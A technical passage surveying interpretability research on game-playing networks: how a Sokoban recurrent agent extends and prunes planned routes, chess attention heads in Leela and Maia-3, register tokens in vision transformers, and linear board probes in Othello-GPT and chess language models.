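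Suppose a box is at row 1, column 1, and a target is at row 3, column 3, with open floor around them. The box can go down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice. The table shows which squares on these two routes are active at each stage, written as (row, column).

| Stage | "Box down" active at | "Box right" active at |
|---|---|---|
| After the encoder | (1, 1), (2, 3) | (1, 1), (3, 2) |
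| After one linear extension | (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 3), (2, 3) | (1, 1), (1, 2), (3, 1), (3, 2) |

One round completes both routes, and the turn kernels then strengthen the squares where the straight parts meet. On their own, the linear kernels would extend the routes too far, for instance onto the target square. Negative contributions from the encoder and from channels that mark targets and other objects cancel this excess at targets, at walls and beside boxes.

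The box can take only one of the routes, but both "down" and "right" are active on its square. In a real level with two equally good routes, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the two directions started with similar activations. The slightly stronger one, "down", suppressed the other over the next two steps. When the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. They call this mechanism winner-takes-all. It operates only among the short-term channels, so the long-term channels can keep a later plan for the same square.

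The weights for this competition appeared early in training. The researchers compared how strongly each direction's channels excite themselves with how strongly they affect the other directions' channels, and found the full pattern of self-excitation and mutual inhibition in place after about 19 million of the two billion steps.

### Pruning dead ends

The extension kernels can also remove a route, because they pass on negative values as well as positive ones. In a 20-by-20 level, Taufeeque and colleagues traced a route growing backward from the target. At a junction it could continue straight or turn, and it continued straight because the linear kernels were stronger. It then met a wall, turned and ran into a second wall. The wall squares there had strongly negative activations, which spread back along the route and weakened it at the junction. The other branch then became active and joined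 the route growing from the box.

To test this explanation, the researchers made the negative values at the second wall positive. The network then failed to abandon the dead end and tried to complete the route through the wall.

They repeated the test on 512 levels, in cases where a planned move lost more than half its activation in one step after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term channels. The lower figure may be because negative values in the short-term channels also come from the winner-takes-all competition and from heuristics that avoid unsolvable positions. The evidence for pruning is therefore clearer for moves further in the future.

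### Travel time and the pooling shortcut

The DRC runs nine convolutional layers for each move, so they can carry information at most nine squares before the agent acts. This limit affects which route the agent chooses. It normally takes the shorter of two routes, which the extension kernels could explain, since a shorter route usually connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route. When they wrote both routes into the network's memory, each two squares short of the target, the agent took the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two, the agent took the shorter one.

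More time also improves the plan. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used probes to study the same network and gave it "thinking steps", in which it receives the same picture again and its chosen action has no effect. Six thinking steps at the start raised the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 4.7 percentage points.

The agent also gains time on its own, by walking in a circle before it touches a box. During these cycles, the plan that the probe reads grows by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37 at matching times in other episodes. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of the early cycles, which suggests that most of these cycles serve to gain time. The agent probably uses some of the extra time to choose between routes as well as to extend them, but these measurements do not separate the two.

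Pooling avoids the distance limit because it feeds the grid-wide mean and maximum back to every square. Taufeeque and colleagues traced how pooling spreads information about the agent's next move. At the second of the three ticks, a channel for the chosen direction becomes active at the agent's own square. By the third tick, the pooled next-action channel for that direction is active at every square. Three convolutional layers could have carried the signal only three squares in that time.

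Max pooling over the grid can signal that some square is active but not which one, because the maximum is the same wherever it occurs. This suits a fact about the whole situation, such as the next move, but a route requires information about each square separately. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), the paper that introduced the DRC, tests Sokoban agents with pooling and two other added connections removed, and concludes that the results justify including them.

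### Boards larger than the training grid

The extension kernels are the same at every square, so they can extend a route across squares that did not exist during training. On larger boards, a small classifier from the 2024 study replaces the DRC's output stage. Taufeeque and colleagues built it from four linear probes, one for each action, that read 32 channels at every square. They combined the probes' outputs over the grid using the mean, the maximum and the share of positive values. The classifier has 4 × 32 = 128 probe weights, three mixing weights and four constants, for a total of 135 parameters.

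Nearly all the weight in the mixture went to the mean. This suits channels that hold the same value at every square, since their mean does not depend on board size. The researchers then ran the network on levels from collections made for human players.

| Size of level | Levels | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No side longer than 10 | 486 | 221 | 45% |
| One side longer than 10 | 203 | 38 | 19% |
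| Both sides longer than 10 | 484 | 64 | 13% |

The largest solved levels have 378 squares, 3.8 times as many as the training grid. The success rate falls as levels get larger, but the collections also differ in difficulty. In one easy collection, the network solved 74% of the 19 levels with both sides longer than 10. In another, which has no levels that large, it solved none of the 40 levels. The table therefore shows that the body can work on larger boards, but not how much size alone reduces its success.

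Levels that repeat one design give a cleaner test. In zig-zag levels built for this purpose, the agent must push boxes through a series of long, winding lanes. The network solved these levels at sizes up to 15 by 15 but failed at 16 by 16 and above, no matter how many thinking steps it received. This suggests that distance does more than delay the information, since extra steps should otherwise have helped.

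In the later study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that on large levels, the activations along a route weaken as the route gets longer, and the network cannot extend it beyond about 10 to 15 squares. If each extension passed on 85% of the activation, for example, about 20% would remain after 10 squares and less than 1% after 30. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the 85% to 102%, so the signal would no longer fade. In the real network, operations that cap the activations stop such a signal from growing forever.

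The researchers multiplied the network's hidden-state update weights by 1.2, without retraining. The network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25. It also solved a 40-by-40 version of the level with the dead end, which the original network could solve at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30. Because all squares share the same weights, one multiplier strengthened the plan at every square.

Even with stronger weights, routes fade on much larger levels. The multiplier on the weights has to be large enough to sustain a long route but small enough for the network to abandon a bad one. At 1.4 on the 40-by-40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop and could not backtrack, while activations elsewhere changed chaotically. The paper's main text gives 1.4 as the successful factor, but its detailed results show 1.2 working and 1.4 failing.

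### Attention heads that follow the pieces

For each board position, each of Leela's 360 attention heads has a 64-by-64 table of weights, about 1.5 million weights in total. Jenner and colleagues examined these tables for random positions and found heads whose weights closely resemble the legal moves of one type of piece. A knight head links each square mainly to the squares a knight's move away. They counted 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers. These counts depend on the researchers' judgment, and the heads may have other functions.

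Leela could use these heads to compute what a piece would do after a future move. If a rook will land on h4, rook heads can carry information from h4 to the squares the rook would then attack. To test this, Jenner and colleagues removed the attention weights that carry information out of the third move's target square, but only in heads that match the piece making that move. They kept the link back to the piece's starting square so the network could still represent the move. They used puzzles whose solutions continue beyond the third move, so the move had consequences to analyse.

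In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Removing the same links in heads for other piece types, or links from a random square in the matching heads, had little effect. The effect therefore depends on both the square and the piece type. The removed links may also carry information unrelated to the future move, such as which pieces already attack or defend the square.

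### A link back to the first move

For each move, Leela's output head reads only the two squares that the piece moves between. If a later rook move to h4 is the reason to play a knight to g6 now, information from h4 must reach one of the knight move's two squares. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one attention head at a time and found that head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. This head often provides the needed link between squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest attention weight was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square.

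Setting this weight to zero reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The timing also agrees with the square-level patching results, in which patching the first move's target begins to have a larger effect than patching the third move's target at about this depth. In most puzzles, however, removing the weight reduced the log odds by less than 1.5, so Leela probably has other ways to bring the information back.

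The link is most important when the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, as it does in most of the selected puzzles. In the rest, Jenner and colleagues found the opposite result, with the other 4,095 weights mattering more than the link. Cruz also found that L12H12 matters less when the first two moves land on different squares. If all three moves land on one square, two heads in layer 11 matter more. In longer lines, Cruz found that L12H12 also matters for the fifth and seventh moves.

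Sandmann and colleagues repeated the single-weight test on puzzles that Leela solves at an intermediate layer but gets wrong in the end, and found a similar pattern with somewhat smaller effects. In 63.4% of these puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention step, and only the final feed-forward layer, which processes each square separately, changed the answer. In those cases, the information needed for the right move had already reached the relevant squares, so a failure to move it there cannot explain the mistake.

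### Geometry and content in attention

Jenner and colleagues found that the dot-product part of L12H12's attention scores, without the bias that smolgen adds, is enough to identify the third move's target. They did not separate the dot product from the bias for the piece-movement heads.

Monroe and colleagues did separate them in Maia-3, their network for predicting human moves, where Geometric Attention Bias (GAB) has the role of smolgen. For each square that receives information, each head has a row of 64 scores, one for each square that could supply it. The researchers computed these rows for 30,000 positions from online games, then measured how similar one square's rows are across positions and how similar different squares' rows are within a position.

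| Average correlation between rows | GAB | Dot-product attention |
|---|---|---|
| Same square, different positions | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| Different squares, same position | 0.005 | 0.816 |

The GAB rows depend mostly on which square receives the information and change little from game to game, as one would expect if they encode how squares are related. The dot-product rows change with the position, but within a given position they are similar for all receiving squares and mostly favour the same few squares, such as those of important pieces.

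The network adds the dot-product score and the GAB score before applying an exponential, so their effects multiply, because exp(*x* + *y*) = exp(*x*) · exp(*y*). A square therefore receives the most attention when both scores favour it. Monroe and colleagues show this for a white rook on c1. The dot-product score favours important pieces, GAB favours squares a rook's move away, and together they direct attention from the rook's square to a pinned black knight on c5.

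Even a perfectly translation-equivariant pattern can give a low correlation between the rows for different squares, so the value of 0.005 doesn't mean that GAB uses an unrelated pattern for each square. Suppose a head gives a bias of 1 to every square a knight could reach and 0 to all others. A knight reaches eight squares from d4 and eight different ones from e4. The rows for d4 and e4 have a correlation of −1/7, or about −0.14, although one is the other moved by one file. These correlations also ignore the size of the scores, so they do not show which part has more influence on the final attention weights.

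The geometric part also varies somewhat between positions. In a Chessformer network trained for Leela, Monroe and colleagues found a head whose GAB biases cover many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mainly king moves late in it. They report that GAB adapts mostly to the stage of the game and less to where individual pieces stand. The DRC's kernels, by contrast, link the same neighbouring squares in every position, and its multipliers can change only how much of the result each square takes in.

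## When activations and the board fall out of alignment

A position axis lists places in a fixed order, but the entry at row *x* and column *y* need not describe the square at those coordinates. It can also describe a neighbouring square, a patch of several squares or the whole board.

### Maps that sit one square off

When Taufeeque and colleagues laid the channels of their Sokoban network over the level, many of the channels' activations did not line up with it. To measure each channel's offset, they took the 17 maps they had used to check their channel labels and shifted them together by −2 to 2 rows and columns. For each of the 25 possible shifts, they fitted a linear regression that predicted the channel's activations from the shifted maps. The regression with the lowest error gives the channel's offset. They also inspected all 96 channels by eye and found the offsets correct.

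| Where the map sits relative to the board | Channels |
|---|---|
| Aligned | 25 |
| One square up | 30 |
| One square left | 18 |
| One square up and one left | 21 |
| Two squares up and one left | 1 |
| One square down | 1 |

Only four of the 20 box-movement channels are aligned with the board. The paper's figures show the channels after correction, so the channels look better aligned there than in the raw arrays.

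Convolution makes such a shift free. Let *m*(*t*) be a map on a strip of squares, and suppose a channel stores it one square to the left, as *x*(*t*) = *m*(*t* + 1). A later layer that needs Σⱼ *g*(*j*) · *m*(*t* − *j*) can compute the same thing as

Σⱼ *g*(*j*) · *x*(*t* − (*j* + 1)),

which uses the same weights, each moved one place along the filter. The layer that writes the channel moves its own weights to match. The network's output stays the same, so training has no reason to prefer the aligned version.

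A filter can be shifted only if its window has room. If a three-square filter already uses all three places, shifting it pushes one weight out of the window. The board also needs a margin, because a map shifted up loses its top row. In this network, the outermost squares of the 10-by-10 grid are always walls, so a shift of one square loses nothing about the playable area, but a shift of two would. That may be why only one channel is two squares off. The output head can also rule out a shift in the last layer. AlphaZero's policy head reads that layer through 1-by-1 windows, so the information it needs has to be at the right square by then. The DRC's output stage has separate weights for every position, so it can read a shifted map as well as an unshifted one.

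Nearly all the shifts go up or left, which suggests a common cause. The network's encoder has two layers with 4-by-4 windows, and a window of even width has no middle square. If each layer reads from one square before the current one to two squares after it, both vertically and horizontally, then the two layers together read from two squares before to four squares after. That range is centred one square down and to the right, so what the encoder detects would tend to appear one square up and to the left of its true position. This is only an inference from the window sizes, but retraining the network with odd-width windows would test it.

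Whether a channel counts as shifted also depends on its label. A box pushed up lands one square higher, so a map of the squares that boxes are pushed up from, shifted up by one, is identical to an aligned map of the squares where those boxes land. All three "box up" channels are shifted one row up and all five "box left" channels one column left, so some of them could instead be labelled as aligned maps of where boxes land. But no "box down" channel is shifted down and no "box right" channel is shifted right, so relabelling cannot explain the general pattern.

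Some shifts in the weights reflect the game itself. One "agent down" channel copies a "box down" channel one square up, because an agent pushing a box down stands on the square above it. Both channels are aligned with the board despite this shift.

### Why one-square probes still work

Bush and colleagues found that a probe reading a single square does almost as well as one reading a 3-by-3 patch, which seems to conflict with these offsets. However, they studied a different agent, whose design makes shifted maps less likely. Its encoder uses width-3 windows that are centred because the padding is equal on all sides. It also plays on an 8-by-8 grid without the surrounding walls, so a shifted map would lose a row or column of playable squares.

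One-square probes also work fairly well on the network with the offsets. In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues gave a probe the 192 numbers that this network stores at one square across its three layers. The probe predicted box directions with an F1 score of 0.86 on hard levels.

Straight routes help explain this. Suppose a box will move left from columns 6, 5, 4 and 3 in turn. A channel shifted one column left is active at columns 2 to 5. A probe that doesn't correct for the shift correctly marks columns 3, 4 and 5, misses column 6 and wrongly marks column 2, for an F1 score of 0.75. A channel shifted up one row would miss the entire route, but the probe can give such a channel little weight.

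The probe can also combine channels. No "box left" channel is aligned, but one aligned channel marks both down and left moves, and other aligned channels mark down moves alone. A weighted difference between them gives the left moves at the correct square. A shared probe can therefore succeed even when most of the channels a person would pick by name are misaligned.

The detailed scores from Bush and colleagues are consistent with some misalignment in their agent too. The table gives F1 scores for each box-push direction, first for the one-square probe and then for the 3-by-3 probe.

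| Direction | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.80 → 0.92 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.92 |
| Down | 0.84 → 0.93 | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.86 → 0.93 |
| Left | 0.90 → 0.92 | 0.92 → 0.93 | 0.81 → 0.92 |
| Right | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.92 → 0.94 | 0.83 → 0.93 |

All four directions reach nearly the same score at every layer with the patch, but their scores differ with one square, and the weakest direction changes from up at layer 1 to left at layer 3. If the neighbouring squares helped only because routes are continuous, they would probably help all four directions about equally. The uneven gains fit a network that stores some directions slightly off their squares at some layers, but also one that stores those directions at the right squares less clearly, so that context helps more. A search for offsets in this agent could distinguish between these explanations.

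### A grid coarser than the game

In the maze solver, even a perfectly aligned channel cannot have one entry per square, because the game grid is 25 by 25 and the channels that Mini and colleagues studied are 16 by 16. If a channel is stretched evenly over the maze, each of its positions covers about 1.56 squares in each direction.

Since 25 columns share 16 positions, nine positions along each side receive two columns and seven receive one. If each square belongs to the position that contains its centre, the 256 positions divide as follows.

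| Squares sharing a position | Positions | Squares covered |
|---|---|---|
| One | 49 | 49 |
| Two | 126 | 252 |
| Four | 81 | 324 |

Of the 625 squares, 576 (92%) share their position with at least one other square. An edit to one activation in channel 55 cannot distinguish between squares that share a position. When Mini and colleagues measured how well they could steer the agent to each square, two targets at the same position required the same edit, so their scores could differ only because the paths to them differ.

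The network may still keep the finer detail. Several of the 128 channels at a position could together encode where in the patch the cheese lies, and so could the relative activations at neighbouring positions. A probe that reads all the channels might recover the exact square, although a map of one channel cannot show it.

The coarse grid may also help explain why the cheese vector transferred only to mazes where the cheese was within about two squares of its original location. Two squares correspond to about 1.3 positions on that grid, so the vector seems to work when the cheese moves to a neighbouring position, but not much farther.

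### One fact on every square

The Sokoban network's pooled next-action channels carry the agent's next move on every square. Taufeeque and colleagues found three or four of these channels in each of the five networks they trained. Their automatic search averaged a channel over the whole grid and tested how well the average predicted the next move.

A shared probe can pick up such a fact without any sign that it has done so. Suppose its score for some class at square *t* is

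*s*(*t*) = *w* · *a*(*t*) + *v* · *b*,

where *a*(*t*) holds the local activations and *b* the ones that are equal everywhere. The second term raises or lowers the score on all squares together. It cannot help the probe decide which square of a board a box will leave, but it can help across boards. Near the end of a level, for example, almost every square belongs to the class "never". A broadcast signal that little remains to be done would let the probe raise "never" everywhere and score better, although it had learned nothing about any particular square. A baseline probe on one square of the raw board has no such signal, so part of a probe's lead over that baseline could come from broadcast facts.

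The same network also seems to use particular squares for information unrelated to them. In their notes on individual channels, Taufeeque and colleagues describe one whose values on the outer walls rise steadily during an episode, as if tracking time. In another channel, the value at a single square appears to track either time or expected reward. If rows and columns are numbered from zero, as channels are, that square is also on the outer wall. These walls never change, so the network loses little by using their positions for something else. These observations are informal, and the researchers put a question mark after the second.

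### Tokens that stop describing their place

Researchers have measured this kind of reuse much more closely in vision transformers, which cut an image into small patches and give each patch a token. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) examined DINOv2, a family of image networks trained without labels. In its largest model, most output patch vectors had a length below 100, but 2.37% were longer than 150. These outliers appeared mainly in uniform background areas, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

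The researchers trained linear probes on single tokens to compare the outliers with the rest.

| What the probe predicts from one token | Ordinary tokens | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| The patch's position in the image (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The patch's pixels (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| The type of aircraft in the image (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| The type of car in the image (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% |

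An outlier therefore contains less information about its own patch and far more about the whole image. The network adds a position code to every token before the first layer, and this code is also harder to recover from outliers. Averaged over all the probe's guesses, right and wrong, the guessed position was more than six times as far from the true one for outliers as for ordinary tokens. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model recognises redundant patches, discards their local content and uses their tokens to store and process global information.

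The change depends on training and scale. The outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training was complete, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. A small or briefly trained network could therefore pass a test for local content that a larger version would fail.

Darcet and colleagues then added a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. One register was enough to remove the outliers. With DINOv2, a method that locates objects from the patch features improved from 35.3 to 55.4 on a standard test, although it became slightly worse with another network, OpenCLIP. So the model stored global information in the patch tokens when it had no separate tokens for it.

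*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to a small set of neurons that write the large values, and adds registers to trained models without retraining them. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) suggests that a network's summary of an image may be harder to trace back to places in the image if the network builds it from registers instead of patches. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) uses registers to exchange information between several images and keeps them for later tasks.

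The definition of an outlier also matters. Darcet and colleagues chose their cutoff because the vector lengths fell into two clear groups. To compare models, *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead treats the longest 2% of vectors in each as outliers. That rule finds outliers even in a model whose lengths form a single group, so its outliers matter only if they also hold less local information.

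The experiments on Leela and Maia-3 described earlier do not settle whether chess tokens drift in this way. The dot-product part of Maia-3's attention mostly favours the same few squares, such as those holding important pieces, but squares serving as registers would produce the same pattern. If some of the favoured squares were empty and far from the main play, that would point to registers.

Leela's output heads work against drift because they read the tokens square by square, so most squares have to keep usable information about themselves until the end of the network. But on any given board, some squares aren't involved in any legal move, and the policy head doesn't need information about those. The patching results are limited evidence about drift because the two boards in each pair differ by only one small change. If a token held a general summary of the game, that summary might be almost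 the same on both boards, and swapping it would then have little effect.

The vision experiment would transfer easily to chess. One would sort Leela's token vectors by length, then test how well a probe can identify the square and its piece from the longest vectors and from the others. One would also train a second probe to predict a fact about the whole game, such as the likely result, from one token at a time.

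### Checking the alignment

The most direct way to check a convolutional network for misalignment is to search over shifts. The search should use separate data for choosing the shift and for scoring it, because the best of 25 regressions, one per shift, will score higher than the others even on noise. In the Sokoban network, the only channel that appears to be offset one square down has no label, and its activations correlate at only 0.33 with the regression's predictions, so its offset is less certain than most. A shared probe can be tested by fitting it to the activations at each of the 25 shifted positions and checking whether the score peaks at zero shift. This test will miss channels that are shifted in different directions, since no single shift corrects them all.

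Comparing probe sizes reveals channels whose activations are offset from the board, but a larger patch also adds context. A probe that reads each channel once, at that channel's own offset, would help separate the two effects. For the Sokoban agents, it would have 160 weights, the same as the one-square probe. If it performed as well as the 3-by-3 probe, misalignment would explain the gap between the two original probes. If it did no better than the one-square probe, the larger patch was probably helping by adding context. Subtracting each channel's board-wide average before fitting would remove most of what a probe could gain from facts broadcast across the board.

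The remaining check is to change the activations at the square in question. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues used the smallest edit that raises a probe's score to a chosen level α:

*h*′ = *h* + *p* · max(0, α − *p* · *h*) / ‖*p*‖²

Here *h* is the vector of activations at the square and *p* is the vector of the probe's weights for the desired direction. The edit also set the scores of the other directions to zero. It redirected a box as intended in 49.3% of attempts. The 82.5% reported for the same probe is the share of cases in which at least one of the three alternative directions worked.

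The researchers suggest that some edits failed because they changed only one square and left contradictory information at others. The offsets could make this worse because the shifted channels at each position describe neighbouring squares. Editing one position therefore changes parts of the plan for those neighbours and leaves some of the plan for the intended square unchanged.

A causal test also needs a control for location. Bush and colleagues compared their probe vectors with random vectors added at the same squares, which tests whether the direction of the edit matters. Adding the same probe vectors one square away would test whether the square matters. If that redirected the agent just as often, the original edit would not show that the agent stores the information at the square where the probe found it.

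## Game networks whose activations are not laid out by position

In every network discussed so far, a researcher who wants to know about h4 can start with the activations at that square's position, even if the features turn out to be offset by one square. Some other game-playing networks have no such position to start from, because they receive a list of moves instead of a board, or receive a board and mix all its squares together early on. Probes can still recover the board from several of these networks, so comparing the two kinds can show what the layout itself contributes.

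### A whole board in every move token

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move flips the opposing discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to give a legal next move after a list of earlier moves. It has eight layers and 512 numbers per token, and it learned from 20 million random games. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, since the four central squares are full from the start. The training data did not include the arrangement of the squares. The trained network's first choice was illegal in 0.01% of cases.

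This network indexes its tokens by the order of play. A token for C4 names a square, but its index depends on when someone played there. After twenty moves, 40 squares are still empty and have no token. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The network predicts the next move from the latest token's vector alone, so that vector must contain all the board information the prediction requires.

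Li and colleagues trained probes on this vector to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, while a probe with a hidden layer was wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer. They concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) got a linear probe to work by labelling each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white.

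| Probe and labels | First of eight depths | Fourth | Seventh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 96.3% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| Linear, untrained network | 37.0% | 35.5% | 34.4% |

The first linear probe fails because the network encodes a black disc as "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's. The code for "black" therefore flips from move to move, much as a code can flip at the edge of the board. In this case, labelling discs "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white" removes the variation.

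The moves themselves reveal much of the board, so some of this accuracy needs no computation by the network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much by training classifiers on a summary of who placed each disc, without working out any flips. These reached 80% for black/white/empty, which is more than the linear probe's 74%. For mine/yours/empty they reached 81%, against 99% for the linear probe. Garg expresses a probe's score as a share of the available room for improvement,

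*U* = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the floor is the score from the simple summary and the ceiling is 1, because the moves determine the board completely. The mine/yours probe recovers 92% of that room. Most of what the flips add to the board is therefore available to a linear probe, even though the network has no slot for any square.

The network also uses this information. Li and colleagues edited its activations until their nonlinear probe classified a chosen disc as flipped, then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board. They found an average of 0.12 errors (moves wrongly included or left out), compared with 2.68 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding one of the linear probe's directions at every layer. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors on average (2.72 without the edit), and erasing one left 0.02 (2.73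 without). Changing a different square in Othello-GPT requires a different vector at the same place, whereas Bush and colleagues changed different squares in the Sokoban agent by adding the same vector at different places.

Each square's directions also seem to be the only linear record of that square's state. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) trained a probe for each square after the sixth layer, with an accuracy of 99.4%. Removing the two directions that separate a square's three classes and retraining the probe cut this to 33%, which the paper equates with random guessing. The retrained probe failed to recover the state either way, but 33% is a little odd unless the score weights the three classes equally, because always answering "empty" would be right about 47% of the time on ordinary positions.

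### Can one probe serve all the squares?

A probe that shares its weights across squares doesn't work on Othello-GPT, because all 64 squares have the same input vector and so would get the same answer. Nanda and colleagues therefore needed separate weights for every square, 64 × 3 × 512 = 98,304 in all. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, a 2023 paper on the same network, also uses one map from 512 numbers to 64 × 3 scores. The extra weights were practical to train in this case, since Nanda and colleagues' probes converged after about 100,000 training samples.

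A probe can share weights if it also receives the identity of the square. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, gave each square a learned code *r*(*s*) and each disc state a learned code *f*(*c*), where the states are mine, yours and empty. A single learned map turns the token's vector into a small table *B*, and the score for state *c* on square *s* is

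*r*(*s*) · *B f*(*c*).

This probe uses 52 numbers for each square code and two for each state code. It reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 weights, about 58% as many as the separate probes use. Editing the network through these codes changed its moves as reliably as editing along the separate probes' directions.

That comparison overstates the amount of shared structure. A choice among three states depends only on the differences between their scores, so two directions per square are enough. Separate probes therefore need only 64 × 2 × 512 = 65,536 weights, and the factorised probe uses about 14% fewer. Lee and colleagues also compared the factorised probe with a general compression method, which reached only 85% with the same number of weights. But they applied that method to probes they had already trained, whereas they trained the factorised probe under its constraints from the start, which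 probably helped it.

The square codes provide better evidence of shared structure. Lee and colleagues looked up the squares with the most similar codes and found that about 60% were neighbours on the board. The numbers of rows and columns between two squares accounted for 54% of the variation in how similar their codes were. As a control, the researchers replaced the network's activations with random vectors that encode the same boards, and this figure fell to 24%. So the network contains something like the board's geometry in the relations between directions, not in the shape of the array.

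Lee and colleagues fitted the codes with labels from all 64 squares and do not claim that the network itself stores the board in this factorised form. A harder test would leave a few squares out of the fitting, predict their codes from those of their neighbours, and check whether the probe could read those squares. A shared probe on the Sokoban agent has no weights specific to any square, so it could easily pass the equivalent test if the agent's code is as uniform as the evidence suggests.

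### How each token gets its board

The network can easily work out which Othello squares are empty, because a square stays occupied once someone plays there. It only has to collect the list of played squares. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer do this by copying earlier moves into later tokens. The direction these heads write for a move is almost the opposite of the probe's "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. A probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first layer's attention and 98.9% immediately after it.

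Ownership is harder to compute because a disc can flip many times. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits the mine/yours coding. The informal analysis *exploring how othellogpt computes its world model* describes a case at the 19th position in a game, where the token's vector initially marked D3 as the opponent's. Attention then changed the marking to the current player's, apparently using an earlier token that had already recorded a flip at D3.

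Late in the game, the network often gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than all 64 squares. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Their edits still changed the predicted moves in these positions, so the network seems to use the board alongside some other method.

Models trained on the text of chess games behave much like Othello-GPT but use smaller tokens. *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024) describes a 50-million-parameter transformer trained on 5 million games to predict the next character in strings such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". It plays at roughly 1300 Elo, and linear probes can recover the board from its activations. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) presents this work as extending the Othello experiments to real games.

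The move Nf3 takes up three tokens in this notation, and it is unclear what the board looks like after the "f". *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) explains that researchers therefore read the board at the full stop after each move number, and that some other characters carry little information about the board. A linear probe at the full stop has an F1 score of 0.99, or 0.98 excluding empty squares and the initial board state.

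The same paper reports that linear probes on chess models worked for mine/yours labels but not for white/black ones. White always moves next at a full stop, so "mine" and "white" are the same label there. The difference can therefore appear only if the probes also read tokens where Black is to move.

Less is known about how a chess model trained on game text computes the board. In a 2025 workshop paper, *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, Mei describes the mechanism as previously unknown and proposes an algorithm for it.

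### Do move tokens fail to specialise?

Monroe and colleagues use these findings to argue for square tokens. A transformer processes its tokens in parallel, so ideally each token would do a different part of the work, which Monroe and colleagues call specialization. They cite Karvonen and Mei as emerging evidence that models with move tokens instead reconstruct the whole board at every token.

Probes confirm that Othello-GPT builds a nearly complete board at each token. Each board represents a different stage of the game, and the network makes a prediction from it. The network repeats this process largely because its training task requires a legal next move after every move. Othello-GPT processes a whole game of up to 60 positions with fewer than 64 tokens, whereas Leela uses 64 tokens to choose one move in a single position.

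The stronger form of the argument is about capacity. Leela has 64 × 768 = 49,152 numbers per layer for a single position, and each token can concentrate on one square. A move token in Othello-GPT has 512 numbers for the whole board, though attention also gives it access to earlier tokens. This is clearly enough for Othello, but it could be a serious limit for strong chess, where many facts about each square matter.

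Move tokens also specialise to some degree. Each Othello token supplies its own move to all later tokens, and a full stop in chess text carries much more board information than some other characters. These roles depend on when a move occurred or on the grammar of the notation, so they don't help locate the information about a particular square, such as h4, in the activations.

Models that use one token per square have done better at predicting human chess moves, but the comparisons do not isolate the effect of the choice of token. Monroe and colleagues compare their Maia-3 models with Allie, which reads the game as a sequence of moves, and with Maia-2, which turns convolutional channels into tokens.

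| Model | Tokens | Parameters | Past positions or moves in the input | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, largest | Squares | 79 million | Yes | 57.1% |
| Maia-3, smallest | Squares | 5 million | Yes | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, smallest, no history | Squares | 5 million | No | 54.0% |
| Allie, without search | Moves | 355 million | Yes | 55.7% |
| Maia-2 | Channels | 23 million | No | 52.0% |

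The smallest Maia-3 comes within 0.3 points of Allie with about one-seventieth of the parameters, but the models differ in their training, position encoding and output head as well as their tokens. Monroe and colleagues also question whether a list of past moves suits chess, where the current position contains almost everything relevant to the next move. Their own model gains 1.4 points from seeing earlier positions, so the past helps predict human moves, even if it doesn't help find the best one. A fair test of specialisation would train two networks of equal size on the same games, one with a token per square and one with a token per move, and measure how much information about the board each token's vector contains.

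### Channels as tokens

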